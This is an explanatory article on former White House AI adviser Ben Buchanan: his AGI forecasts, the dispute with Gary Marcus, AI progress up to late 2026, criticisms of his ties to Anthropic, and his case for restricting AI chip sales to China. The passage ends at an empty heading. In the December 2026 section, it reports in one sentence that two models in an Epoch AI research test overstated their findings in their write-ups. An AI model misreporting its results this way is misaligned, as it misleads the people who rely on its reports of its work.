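# Ben Buchanan after the White House: his warnings about AGI and his case for chip export controls

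## From White House advisor to Johns Hopkins professor

Ben Buchanan is an American scholar of cybersecurity and artificial intelligence (AI). He advised President Joe Biden on AI and now teaches at the Johns Hopkins School of Advanced International Studies (SAIS) in Washington. In government, he helped design the restrictions that keep the most powerful American AI chips out of China. Since leaving office in January 2025, he has argued that machines able to match people at nearly all intellectual work may be close. He has also argued that the United States should keep withholding those chips from China and that the federal government must work out a new relationship with the companies building AI.

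Buchanan first studied hacking between states. After earning degrees at Georgetown University and a doctorate at King's College London, he published *The Cybersecurity Dilemma* (2017), about how one country's defensive intrusions into another's networks can look like preparations for attack. *The Hacker and the State* (2020) is about how governments use hacking in everyday rivalry. He also taught at Georgetown. According to *Ben Buchanan*, published by the university's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), he directed the center's CyberAI Project. CSET is a think tank that supplies policymakers with research on new technologies.

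In ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber*, an interview Jordan Schneider recorded in late 2025, Buchanan described how he turned to AI. He saw cyber operations as a cat-and-mouse game, interesting "as far as it goes", and by about 2015 he thought AI was heading towards something larger. Between 2018 and 2020, one technical finding convinced him that AI would matter for international affairs.

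### Compute, scaling laws and AGI

Compute is the computing power, mainly from specialised chips, that developers use to train and run AI models. Training adjusts billions of numbers inside a model so that it learns from data, and running the model means using it to answer users' requests. Both require many chips, and the most capable models require the most.

In the summer of 2020, Buchanan published a *Foreign Affairs* essay called "The U.S. Has AI Competition All Wrong". He later told ChinaTalk that he had argued the country should focus on computing power instead of data. Many commentators on the rivalry with China were more interested in data at the time. They argued that Chinese companies would have more material to learn from because China had more people online and looser privacy rules.

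The evidence behind this was new. Earlier in 2020, Dario Amodei and a team who later founded the AI company Anthropic had published a paper on scaling laws, which are measured patterns in how AI models improve predictably as compute, data and model size grow. In May, OpenAI introduced GPT-3, a language model far larger and better than its predecessors. Buchanan told Schneider that the scaling laws paper "put real math behind the intuition" a few people already had, and that GPT-3 showed large investments were making models more capable.

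The mathematics is simple in outline. Researchers train a series of models, small to large, and measure the loss of each one, a number for how badly it predicts text that it has not seen before. When data and model size grow in step with compute, the loss falls along a power law:

L(C) ≈ a · C^(−α)

Here C is the compute used in training, a is a constant and α is a small positive exponent. If α is 0.05, for example, ten times the compute multiplies the loss by about 0.89, a cut of 11 per cent, and a hundred times the compute cuts it by about 21 per cent. The loss falls dependably, but each further cut of 11 per cent takes ten times as much compute as the one before.

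A developer who has fitted the scaling curve on small models can estimate the loss of a much bigger one before training it. Buchanan's conclusion for governments was that, if capability follows compute, the country with more chips can expect better models, and that chips are easier to withhold than data. Anyone can copy a dataset, but only a few firms in the world can make advanced chips, and even fewer can build the machines needed to make them.

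Scaling laws describe a model's prediction error, or loss. They do not specify the loss at which a model will be able to write a working program or plan an experiment, and they are observed trends that may not hold outside the range researchers have measured. Forecasting human-level AI from them requires a further premise, that falling loss will keep producing broader ability. Buchanan accepts that premise, and his claims about the future depend on it. He told ChinaTalk that when he entered government, he believed his hypotheses about AI and compute were sound "but couldn't prove to anyone" that they were. By late 2025 he thought events had borne them out.

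Many people expect this progress to lead to artificial general intelligence, or AGI, an AI system that can do almost any cognitive task a human can. This definition excludes manual work. "Almost any" is vague enough that people can disagree about when a system qualifies, and those who give dates for AGI often have somewhat different systems in mind.

Buchanan's third book takes a more balanced view of data, algorithms and compute than the essay's title suggests. *The New Fire* (2022), written with his CSET colleague Andrew Imbrie, gives each a chapter of 20 to 26 pages. By the time the book came out, both men were on leave to serve in the Biden administration.

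### Four years in the White House

Buchanan served under several titles for the whole of Biden's term, from 2021 to January 2025. An author's note to *The New Fire* lists him as an assistant director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, and the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Ben Buchanan* adds a post as Director for Technology and National Security on the National Security Council, the president's forum for foreign and defence policy. His last and best-known title was White House Special Advisor for AI, though its starting date is uncertain. Harvard Law School's *A Conversation with Ben Buchanan on National Security and AI Policy* dates it from 2021, the year he joined the White House, but Buchanan describes it as the job he held "by the end", after several promotions. He had it by June 2024, when the Washington AI Network (2024) interviewed him under that title.

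His largest project was the export controls on advanced chips that the administration issued in October 2022. Export controls ban the sale of listed goods and technology abroad or require a licence for it. A small group of officials, including Buchanan, spent 2021 and 2022 getting the chip controls through the government while their superiors were mostly occupied with Covid, Afghanistan and Ukraine. He later worked more on domestic policy, with the office of the president's chief of staff. Biden's executive order on AI of October 2023 used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law, to make companies hand over the results of their safety tests. The administration also set up the AI Safety Institute, a government body for testing advanced models, and in October 2024 Biden signed the National Security Memorandum on AI, which directed defence and intelligence agencies on adopting and protecting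 the technology. Buchanan told ChinaTalk that the government hired probably more than a thousand people for AI work in 2023 and 2024. He also pushed for the AI Cyber Challenge, a contest in which the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, tested whether machine-learning systems could find and fix software flaws.

Buchanan said in the same interview that someone from an AI company could have gone into much more depth on how developers train a reasoning model. His advantage was that he understood the subject well enough to explain it to the president and to senior staff who had many other responsibilities. He had to learn the bureaucracy on the job. He recalled a meeting in which an official congratulated "Professor Buchanan" on working out the theory and told him that the people in the room were doing practice.

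### Back to the university

SAIS hired Buchanan in 2025. His biographical page at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center gives his title as Dmitri Alperovitch Assistant Professor and his White House years as 2021 to 2025. Alperovitch co-founded the cybersecurity company CrowdStrike. When students ask how to prepare for a career in policy, Buchanan usually tells them to get closer to the technology. He has had to do some of that himself, because for nearly all of his time in the White House, he told ChinaTalk, staff could not use the new AI tools on government computers, even on unclassified networks. He now asks Claude, Anthropic's model, to edit his drafts aggressively.

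His public work since then has extended beyond chips. In October 2025, a student journalist asked him about automated systems whose mistakes can deprive a person of life, liberty or privacy. He replied that this area of law and thought is "not that well developed", according to the SAIS Observer's *Side-Channel with Professor Ben Buchanan* (2025). In January 2026, he spoke at a Harvard event whose organisers raised the question of whether "race" is the right way to think about competition with China.

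The longest statement of Buchanan's views is *The Bitter Struggle: Superintelligence, Superpowers, and the Fate of the World*, a book for general readers that he wrote with Tantum Collins, another former White House technology official. Crown announced it for 10 November 2026. According to the publisher's summary, they argue that democracies must not lose the contest over AI, that inventing the technology is only the first part of that contest, and that democracies are so far failing at the next part, putting it to use. They expect the hardest conflicts to arise inside democracies, where each decision sets security against liberty or speed against caution. The summary also says that humanity may soon create systems that "outperform humans at virtually every cognitive task". That is a higher bar than AGI as defined above, since a system could match people at most tasks without beating them.

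Buchanan found the book harder to write than he expected. He told Schneider that chips, algorithms, China, jobs and privacy are all connected, and that a writer has to put them in some order.

### The dispute over his independence

A former official who predicts a technological upheaval is more persuasive if he has no stake in the companies that would profit from it. Ezra Klein relied on this point when he interviewed Buchanan for *The New York Times* in March 2025. Belshaw's *Heaven is high, and the emperor is far away* quotes Klein telling listeners that Buchanan did not work for an AI lab and was "not being paid by the big A.I. labs" to say that the technology was coming.

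By the end of the year, that description needed qualifying. While discussing an Anthropic report on Chinese hackers with ChinaTalk, Buchanan said, "I do some advising for Anthropic and other cyber and AI companies." He added that he had played no part in the report. He did not name the other companies or say what the work involved, whether he was paid, or when it started. The Daily Beast's *Biden Staffers Find Powerful New Home to Keep Up Fight Against Trump* also calls him an adviser to Anthropic. The article places Biden's withdrawal from the 2024 election "last summer" and mentions a hire in March as already past, so it must date from 2025, no earlier than the very end of March, the month of the Klein interview. No published account says when the advising began, so it would be unfair to assume that Klein was wrong when he spoke. But readers should weigh Buchanan's statements from late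 2025 onwards knowing that he advises a company that has publicly urged stricter chip controls.

Critics have also looked for a conflict of interest in his years in government. The Washington Examiner made the fullest case in *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026), using records it obtained under the Freedom of Information Act. Jason Matheny, the founding director of CSET, held senior White House posts from March 2021 to June 2022. He brought in Buchanan under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, which lets federal agencies borrow specialists from universities and think tanks. Nearly all of CSET's money at the time came from Open Philanthropy, a foundation that gave it $97 million between 2019 and 2021. The foundation's money came mainly from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Moskovitz was also a major investor in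 Anthropic's first funding round, which raised $124 million in early 2021.

Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, had objected to such arrangements in letters to federal agencies in 2024. He saw "reasonable concerns" that borrowed AI staff were shaping policy to benefit their organisations' funders, and he named Moskovitz. He also accused large AI companies of steering the administration from the inside to hold back competitors.

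Buchanan told the Washington Examiner that he had "scrupulously complied with all legal and ethics rules" and had answered only to Biden and senior White House staff. He said that Congress had passed the law to bring technical academics into government, and that President Trump had also used it to hire AI experts.

Some details in the newspaper's own account help Buchanan's case. Georgetown kept paying his salary, but the federal government reimbursed the university every month. The newspaper also concedes that his ties to CSET do not prove that the think tank or its donors dictated his opinions. He had argued in print for the importance of compute in the summer of 2020, before Anthropic raised its first money, so Moskovitz's investment cannot explain how Buchanan came to hold that view. But his reply does not address the subtler complaint about selection. A donor can influence policy without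 dictating anything by funding an institution full of people who already agree with him, if the government then recruits from it. Tarun Chhabra, who led much of the work on technology at the National Security Council, had also been a fellow at CSET. How much this should worry anyone depends on the merits of the chip controls.

The Washington Examiner notes that Anthropic had urged the new administration to keep the export controls, but its statement that Trump "ultimately rescinded the rule restricting chip exports" needs correcting, because there were several such rules. In May 2025, his Commerce Department withdrew the AI diffusion rule, which Biden's officials had issued in their last days in office to govern chip sales to most of the world. The October 2022 controls on China, which Buchanan worked on, remained in place, although the Trump administration later approved sales of some chips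 that it could have blocked.

David Sacks, Trump's AI and crypto czar, has complained more broadly about Anthropic. In October 2025 he accused the company of "regulatory capture" and of frightening the public to win rules that suit it, according to Nolan's *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration* (2025). In a later post on X, which MRC Free Speech America reported in *Trump AI Czar Sacks Blasts Biden Ties* (2026), he asked where Biden's AI staff had gone to work "as soon as the admin was over" and answered that it was Anthropic. Chhabra took a job there, and so did Elizabeth Kelly, who had worked on AI at Biden's National Economic Council. The Information reported that the company's hiring of former Biden staff had annoyed Trump's AI officials well before Sacks's post. Sacks did not name Buchanan in the remarks quoted, and the charge only partly fits him,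 because he went to a university and advises Anthropic from outside.

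## The March 2025 warning that AGI was near

On 4 March 2025, six weeks after Buchanan left the White House, *The New York Times* released its columnist Ezra Klein's interview with him on the podcast *The Ezra Klein Show*, under the title "The Government Knows A.G.I. Is Coming". The episode contained three separate claims: Klein's date for AGI, a looser forecast from Buchanan, and the title's assertion about what the government knew.

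### Who predicted what

Klein gave the most definite date, relying largely on what others had told him. In the show's summary of New York Times Opinion's *The Government Knows AGI is Coming*, he wrote that people at AI labs, researchers who follow their work and former White House officials had told him AGI was "arriving in just a couple of years". In the interview he spoke of a technology "landing in a two- to three-year time frame", which means between March 2027 and March 2028. According to Marketing AI Institute's *The Government Knows AGI Is Coming (And We’re Not Ready)*, he said experts had earlier expected it to take 5 to 15 years.

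Commentators disagree about when Buchanan expected AGI. Marketing AI Institute understood him to mean within a few years, probably during Donald Trump's second term, which ends in January 2029. In *Nobody knows what to do about AGI*, the technology journalist Timothy B. Lee (2025) wrote that Buchanan expected "transformative AI", a term usually defined by the size of AI's effects on society, "before the end of the decade". Buchanan's own words were vaguer than either account. He said AGI was "coming pretty soon" and Biden's team had laid foundations for something that would not arrive while they were in office. It is fair to hold him to a forecast that AGI was likely by about the end of 2029, but not to Klein's figure of two or three years.

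Buchanan defined AGI as a system "capable of doing almost any cognitive task a human can do", while the show's summary set a higher standard, describing a system that can beat humans at almost any such task. In *Ezra Klein’s new take on AGI*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus accepted Buchanan's definition as reasonable but criticized the timeline.

The episode's title made the strongest claim. Buchanan had already left government, so he could describe only what people in the previous administration had believed. In an online discussion of the episode, one reader objected that the US government is too large and incoherent to know anything more complicated than a few headlines, even if some people or agencies within it understand AI well. Another replied that a government does know something once it gives the subject its full attention. Someone responded that governments have often misunderstood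 problems that had their full attention. Someone else pointed out that the new administration was deliberately breaking with what its predecessor had learned.

Marcus agreed that influential people believed AGI was imminent, and named Buchanan, Elon Musk and the heads of several AI companies. But officials can believe a forecast without knowing that it is right, and Washington has not settled on one view since. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* describes how, about a year after Vice President JD Vance's February 2025 speech on AI in Paris, a growing number of agencies and Trump officials were coming to share safety fears that the administration had once dismissed. But in September 2026, *What you need to know about the AI guardrails debate* (Hallas, 2026) reported that Trump himself had largely dismissed such concerns as fearmongering.

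### The lines on the graph

Buchanan argued that AI systems have been improving along measurable trends that, if they continue, will lead to AGI fairly soon. Because systems that capable would have large effects on security and the economy, he concluded that the government should start preparing before it can list every measure it will need.

His evidence for the trends was mainly the scaling laws, which he told ChinaTalk in late 2025 had held for five years. He saw "no signs of AI progress slowing down" and thought it might be speeding up, because AI had begun to improve the process of building AI. His example was AlphaEvolve, a Google system that he credited with doing matrix multiplication, a core operation in training, 23 per cent better after half a century without a change of method. He had combined two separate results. Google reported in 2025 that AlphaEvolve made one routine used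 in training its Gemini models 23 per cent faster, which cut total training time by only 1 per cent. The system also found a way to multiply certain small matrices in 48 steps, where a method from 1969 took 49.

Marcus saw "almost zero chance" of AGI within two to three years. He named four abilities that an AGI would need and that language models lacked:

- applying an abstract rule to new cases, however little they resemble the training data
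- reasoning reliably with abstractions
- keeping track of individuals and their properties without hallucinating, that is, without making things up
- understanding complex sentences

Marcus illustrated the gap in generalisation with multiplication. Despite immense amounts of training data, OpenAI's o1-mini, a model trained to reason through problems, failed to multiply long numbers, such as a 20-digit number by a 19-digit one. Most people cannot do that in their heads either, but Marcus's point was that a system that has learned the procedure can apply it to numbers of any length, while one that has absorbed many examples may fail when the numbers get longer.

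He had published the same list in *The Algebraic Mind* in 2001. He thought it very unlikely that researchers would solve all four problems in three years, since nobody had found a principled solution to any of them in a quarter of a century, despite half a trillion dollars of investment. He saw no reason to think AGI impossible, but he expected a slog, with some solutions coming soon and others much later.

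Marcus also argued that progress was slowing. OpenAI had meant its Orion project to become GPT-5, but it ran late, and the company released it as GPT-4.5, at a high price and to mixed reviews. Grok 3, from Musk's company xAI, was 15 times the size of Grok 2 and also disappointed many people. Klein and Buchanan discussed none of this, and Marcus thought listeners should have heard it.

This part of Marcus's case was weaker than the list, because one disappointing model could not show that progress had stalled across all methods. GPT-4.5 tested one way of using compute, training a bigger model on more text. Developers were already trying another, training models to reason at length before answering. Marcus conceded in a footnote that one such model, o1, multiplied better than the older GPT-4o, though he suspected that OpenAI had trained o1 specially on mathematics.

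Many researchers shared his doubts about the method. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry's power, cites a survey of nearly 500 AI researchers by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, published in March 2025. Of those who answered, 76 per cent thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. This is a serious objection to a forecast that depends on scaling alone, but it is weaker evidence about when AGI will arrive, because the respondents could have expected new methods to arrive quickly.

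Klein's other evidence was testimony, which is hard to weigh because the former officials and outside researchers may have learned what they knew from the labs. If so, their agreement adds little to the labs' own opinion. Marcus believed that companies that needed high valuations had persuaded officials without technical training that AGI was closer than it was. That explanation fits Buchanan poorly, since published results had convinced him by 2020 that compute was important.

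### What would follow from AGI

Buchanan expected AGI to bring "profound economic, military and intelligence capabilities" and considered American leadership in AI fundamental to national security. In hacking, his own field, a state could use such systems to break into networks on a large scale, then search the stolen data far faster than any team of analysts.

The benefit of reaching AGI first is less clear. Marcus asked whether a six-month lead would bring a permanent advantage, such as a weapon nobody could copy or defeat, or only a modest rise in national income. Competitors had been copying advances in language models almost immediately, and he thought the interview lacked detailed scenarios. Buchanan was more restrained when he later told ChinaTalk that he would never advise a country to "bank its entire future on superintelligence", though he also wouldn't advise it to give up pre-eminence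 in AI.

Buchanan had much less to offer on the economy. Klein told him that if AI were half as big as he seemed to think, it would be "the single most disruptive thing to hit labor markets ever", and that Buchanan's team must have talked about it. Marketing AI Institute found few concrete answers in his reply and concluded that Washington saw AI mainly as a military and intelligence concern. AGI may well transform the economy, but Buchanan did not supply the analysis to support that claim.

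He was more specific about surveillance. Belshaw quotes him as saying that autocratic states in very large countries had always had places they could not reach. He feared that AI would let China's government reach them. In the United States, he saw "a risk of a fundamental encroachment on rights" if police forces used AI widely and without checks, and said that the administration had asked the Department of Justice to draw up principles for AI in criminal justice. A government can watch its citizens closely with AI that cannot do most human jobs, so this part of his warning would still apply even if his forecast of AGI proved wrong.

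### Preparing without a plan

Klein's main frustration was that people would tell him perhaps the most transformative technology in history was a few years away, but when he asked what to do about it, he said, "things get a little hazy". Biden's team had mostly relied on voluntary measures and on asking companies to share safety data. Klein wanted to know why nobody could propose more than chip controls if the change was going to be so large.

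Buchanan answered that there should be "an intellectual humility here". He said that officials have to understand what a policy does and why before they adopt it, and that it is consistent to expect AGI soon "without having the 14-point plan" for 2027 or 2028. He made an exception for chip controls, which he was confident would do good early on. Beyond those controls, the administration had built institutions such as the AI Safety Institute and left its successors to decide how much to regulate as the technology developed.

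Marcus first read Buchanan's remark about "intellectual humility" as a gentle correction of Klein's certainty about dates, and applauded it. He then added a note to his article saying that Klein had emailed to suggest Buchanan was uncertain about what to do, not about when AGI would come, and that Klein "may well be right". The context favours Klein's reading, because Marcus's quotation omits Buchanan's statement that policymakers must understand an action before taking it. The remark therefore does not show that Buchanan doubted his own timeline, although he told ChinaTalk later that year that how good AI will get, and when, was among the most important open questions.

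Others thought his calm showed that he did not believe his own forecast. One participant in the online discussion argued that officials who believed it would be rushing to nationalise or ban the most advanced AI development, because the companies were openly planning to upend the balance of power. The participant doubted that AGI was close, but thought even a 10 per cent chance of superintelligence by 2028 justified decisive action.

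This objection is weaker than it seems, because nationalising an industry is hard to reverse, and a government unsure of what it faces has good reason to prefer steps it will not regret if the forecast is wrong. But Buchanan did not say what evidence should move the government from preparing to acting, which matters because governments act slowly. The chip controls took most of two years to get through, even though he and his colleagues already believed in them when they took office. If AGI was two or three years away, officials who waited to understand it better might have had time for only one more measure of that size.

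Nobody else had a complete answer either, as Lee suggested with his title. Three days after the episode came out, the economist Tyler Cowen put the same question to Klein in Conversations with Tyler's *Ezra Klein on the Abundance Agenda (Ep. 236)* (2025). Cowen asked how the federal government should prepare for AGI and proposed layoffs as an early step. Klein replied that officials must first decide what they want the AI to do. If it produced many more promising drugs, for example, testing would become the bottleneck, and regulators might need more staff. Klein's reply offers a way to work out a plan sector by sector, and it supports Buchanan's point that people can forecast AGI without knowing how to respond to it.

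Some critics would drop AGI from the discussion. *Stop Obsessing Over AGI* (2025), an article from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, praised the Trump administration for leaving the term out of its AI Action Plan. It argued that the term has no clear definition and does not help with the central questions of policy. Marcus wanted the government to hedge by funding research into approaches other than language models. He said that policies such as the chip controls rested almost entirely on AGI being near. Buchanan denies that they did.

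### The forecast in December 2026

None of the deadlines has passed. Klein's window opens in March 2027, and Buchanan's runs for at least another two years. But much of the evidence from the first 21 months favours their views over Marcus's.

The clearest example is in mathematics. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, worked with Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been open since 1859. He released the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities (2026) certified it as correct the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*. That same week, according to AI Forecast Ledger's daily log of AI news, *The Wire* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra identified the maker of an anonymous sketchbook from 1808 in 22 minutes and found a new archival source in the process.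 Marcus had written that there was a "long, long, long way" from writing basic reports to the originality of top scientists. In mathematics, at least, AI covered that distance in under two years, though a human expert worked alongside it on the proof.

Progress on unfamiliar problems is more directly relevant to his list. ARC-AGI-3 tests whether an AI system can work out the rules of game-like environments without instructions. When the ARC Prize Foundation (2026) introduced it in *ARC-AGI-3* in March, people could solve every environment and the leading models scored below 1 per cent. By November, GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 70.3 per cent on the standard setup and 100 per cent on one adapted to OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize results that Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) quoted in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. The gap between those scores shows how much still depends on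 the software around the model. But a rise from below 1 per cent to 70 per cent in eight months is hard to reconcile with the idea that generalisation would remain an obstacle for many years.

The most aggressive forecasts now rest on AI's contribution to AI research. In November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, predicted in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a "Superhuman AI Researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down. This milestone is roughly the point at which a company would rather keep its automated researchers and no human ones than employ the world's best human team without AI. In August, even Daniel Kokotajlo, who had the shortest timeline in the group, had given only a 50 per cent chance of reaching that point before 2029.

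An investigation of Anthropic by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, changed their minds. METR spent 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewing staff, according to *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026) on the Chinese news site ifeng (凤凰网). It estimated that since October 2025 Anthropic's models had been gaining about 29 points a year on a combined set of tests, up from 15, or 1.9 times as fast as before. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 per cent of the current acceleration. On these figures, AI alone would make progress roughly 1.7 times as fast as before, since 80 per cent of the 0.9 increase is about 0.7.

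That is a much larger contribution than AlphaEvolve's 1 per cent, but the estimate is uncertain. Under different assumptions about how hard the test questions were, METR's figure ranged from 1.1, which is hardly any acceleration, to 2.9. The 80 per cent is an acknowledged guess, and the public version of the report leaves out the evidence for ruling out faster growth in training compute as the cause. The forecasters' dates have also shifted a lot within months, so they deserve wide margins of error. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo brought forward his date for a related milestone, the full automation of coding, by more than a year.

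AI did less well in a direct test of research ability. Epoch AI (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. With thousands of dollars to spend on experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 per cent, and both overstated their findings in their write-ups. Newer models did better, but they already knew of the method. AI can evidently speed up research that people direct while still being poor at finding a new direction on its own.

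Models are also weak on reliability, so part of Marcus's case still holds. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best models answered 96 to 98 per cent correctly on a single try. When the researchers required consistent success across repeated tries and close variants of a question, the average fell to 85.8 per cent. Of the wrong answers, 73 per cent involved visual perception, where extra reasoning helped little.

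The questions were chosen so that a failure would be surprising, so the scores probably exaggerate how often models make mistakes in ordinary use. Small error rates still matter in long tasks. A system that gets each step right 97 per cent of the time, and never catches its own mistakes, will complete a 20-step task only about 54 per cent of the time. The gap between models and people has narrowed further on text. SimpleBench, a set of trick questions and everyday reasoning problems, no longer says that ordinary people outscore every model. Its human baseline of 83.7 per cent came from only nine people.

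This record settles some of the 2025 argument. Buchanan was right that capability would keep rising quickly. Marcus was wrong to treat GPT-4.5 as a sign that it would not, and his estimate of "almost zero" was far too low, whatever happens by March 2028. The episode's title did not describe the government accurately in 2025, and it has not since.

Whether AGI arrives on time depends partly on what people agree to call AGI. *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says 'We've achieved AGI.'* (Kahn, 2026) reported that the head of the chip company Nvidia declared in March 2026 that it had already arrived, while recent research papers concluded that it had not. In *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology*, the political scientist Jon Lindsay (2025) found definitions ranging from human-level intelligence, through skill at economically useful thinking, to a new form of superintelligent life. Buchanan's one-sentence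 definition can itself be read in two ways. If a system "can do" a task when it succeeds on a good attempt, the best models of December 2026 are close to meeting his definition on text and further away on vision. If it must succeed as dependably as a competent person, including on long projects that nobody has laid out for it, they do not yet meet it, and Epoch AI's result suggests that they need more than minor improvements.

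## The case against selling advanced AI chips to China

Buchanan thinks the United States should withhold its best AI chips from China whether or not AGI is close. He reasons from four premises:

- AI models improve as developers use more compute, so the supply of chips limits what a country can build.
- The United States and its allies control the best chips.
- If they refuse to sell those chips to China, Chinese developers have less compute and the American lead grows.
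- The lead buys time, which the United States must then use.

The scaling laws are his evidence for the first premise. He defended the second in December 2024, while still in office, at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. In the transcript, *International AI Policy* (CSIS, 2024), he calls the American position "extraordinarily strong" because the other essential suppliers are friendly. Taiwan manufactures the chips, South Korea makes memory, Japan supplies materials and the Netherlands builds the machines that print circuits on silicon. A year later, the House Select Committee on China (2025) put the American share of the world's AI computing power at roughly 75 per cent.

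Some of the best evidence for the third premise comes from Chinese executives. Liang Wenfeng, who runs the AI company DeepSeek, said in July 2024 that money had never been its problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem", according to CSIS's *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*. Wang Qi, a vice-president in Tencent's cloud business, said in May 2025 that tighter controls would widen China's gap with the United States in the short term. Both men had a reason to complain because they want chips, but they were also admitting a weakness to customers and investors.

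Buchanan told ChinaTalk that even the best defence of export controls is that they buy time, and "if we don't use that time, we get zero points". Compute helps most with building the best models. The United States must also win customers abroad and get its own security agencies to use AI, and it could fail at both even if it has more chips than China. It also needs electricity for its data centres, and Buchanan thinks China is far ahead in producing it.

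### Whether the controls need AGI

Contrary to Marcus, Buchanan told ChinaTalk that the chip controls "don't need AGI assumptions to be smart policies". Biden's officials justified the controls in October 2022 by pointing to nuclear weapons and code-breaking. In Buchanan's CSIS interview, the host, Gregory Allen, said public procurement records showed that China was using American chips to modernise its nuclear arsenal. Buchanan called those facts indisputable and added, "that's kind of all you need".

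They are enough to justify a ban on sales to weapons laboratories. But the controls also cut off companies that make search engines, games and chatbots. To justify that, a government must believe either that those companies would share computing power with the military or that the AI they build is itself a strategic asset. Buchanan did not treat the military link as settled. He told ChinaTalk he would love to know how closely Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and DeepSeek work with the Chinese state. The second reason requires powerful AI but not AGI, since a model that finds software flaws faster than human experts would be enough. So Buchanan is right that the policy can be justified without AGI, but a ban this broad makes sense only if AI matters far more than an ordinary commercial technology.

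### How the rules measure a chip

The Commerce Department scores chips by total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it processes. It also uses performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area. This stops companies from avoiding the TPP limit by selling many small, efficient chips for customers to link together.

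TPP = trillions of operations per second × bit length

Performance density = TPP ÷ chip area in square millimetres

Nvidia's published specifications give these results for the two chips at the centre of the dispute, each with an area of about 814 square millimetres:

| | H20 | H200 |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit operations per second | 148 trillion | 989 trillion |
| TPP | 148 × 16 = 2,368 | 989 × 16 = 15,824 |
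| Performance density | 2.9 | 19.4 |
| Memory bandwidth | 4,000 GB/s | 4,800 GB/s |

The department's October 2023 rule restricts any chip with a TPP of at least 4,800, and any chip with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 5.92. A lower tier covers chips with a TPP of at least 2,400 and a density of at least 1.6, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2. The H200's TPP is more than three times the 4,800 limit. Nvidia designed the H20 to fall below every threshold, and its TPP is 32 points short of 2,400. The compute researcher Lennart Heim said in ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY POD*, "you draw some lines, and then new chips get created right below those lines".

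TPP doesn't measure memory, so the H20 is better than its score suggests. A chip running a language model has to fetch the model's numbers from memory repeatedly as it generates text, so memory speed often limits it more than arithmetic speed does. The H20 has 15 per cent of the H200's TPP but 83 per cent of its memory bandwidth. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Trump's Misguided Chips Deal With China* calls the H20 "formidable for deploying AI models to users".

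### Two essays against two decisions

The Trump administration blocked sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China in April 2025 but changed its mind within three months. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, met Trump on 10 July, and four days later the company announced that the White House had assured it of licences, according to Rhodium Group's *Back to the Future*. Buchanan opposed the sales in a *New York Times* essay that month.

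In August, the government made these sales conditional on Nvidia and its rival AMD handing over 15 per cent of the revenue. Matt Pottinger, a chief architect of China policy in Trump's first term, had just signed an open letter calling the H20 decision "a strategic misstep". Chatham House's *Trump's AI chip deal with Nvidia and AMD sets a dangerous precedent* (2025) argued that a levy would do nothing to address such security concerns. The Free Press (2025) quoted Huang telling reporters in Beijing that he hoped to get chips more advanced than the H20 into China.

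He got his wish in December, when Trump said he would allow sales of the H200 in return for a 25 per cent fee. Buchanan and Pottinger responded with a joint article in *The New York Times*. In the opening lines, which the Hoover Institution (2025) reproduced, they accuse Trump of "doubling down on a misguided decision" and describe the H200 as "about six times as powerful" as the H20. They warn that it will help China's military and AI development even more. The ratio is 6.7 by total processing performance (TPP), so their figure is fair for training models. It overstates the difference for running them, because the H200's memory is only 1.2 times as fast as the H20's.

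The Carnegie Endowment (2025) thought the sales might have less practical effect than the initial uproar suggested, though much would depend on how many chips China received. It agreed that any sales carried risks, and estimated that the H200 was about 30 per cent ahead of Huawei's best chip, the Ascend 910C.

### What Buchanan would do differently

Buchanan told ChinaTalk that his view was "always maximalist", and his regrets are about doing too little or acting too late. For example, he wishes officials had used performance density as a measure from the start. The October 2022 rule restricted only chips that combined a total processing performance (TPP) of at least 4,800 with very fast links to other chips. Nvidia kept the processing power, slowed the links and sold China the H800, on which DeepSeek trained its V3 model. The 2023 rule dropped the link-speed test and added performance density.

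He would also have been quicker to restrict high-bandwidth memory, the stacks of memory chips that sit beside an AI processor and feed it data. The administration did not restrict its sale to China until December 2024, 26 months after the first chip controls.

His third regret is about chip-making equipment. The administration restricted American machines first and then persuaded the Netherlands and Japan to join. In December 2024, Buchanan told CSIS that this cooperation would be the legacy the team was proudest of. A year later, an interviewer pointed out that equipment exports to China had doubled after the controls began. Buchanan then described a tougher option, a blanket ban under the foreign direct product rule, which lets Washington control goods made abroad with American technology. The ban would have closed the gap in the controls sooner, but imposing it on Dutch and Japanese companies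 might have damaged some of the goodwill he had praised.

He would also have strengthened enforcement. In May 2026, he and Dean Ball, a former AI adviser in Trump's White House, urged Congress "to tighten controls on the critical technologies that China needs", according to The Week's *AI*.

### Dependence or self-sufficiency

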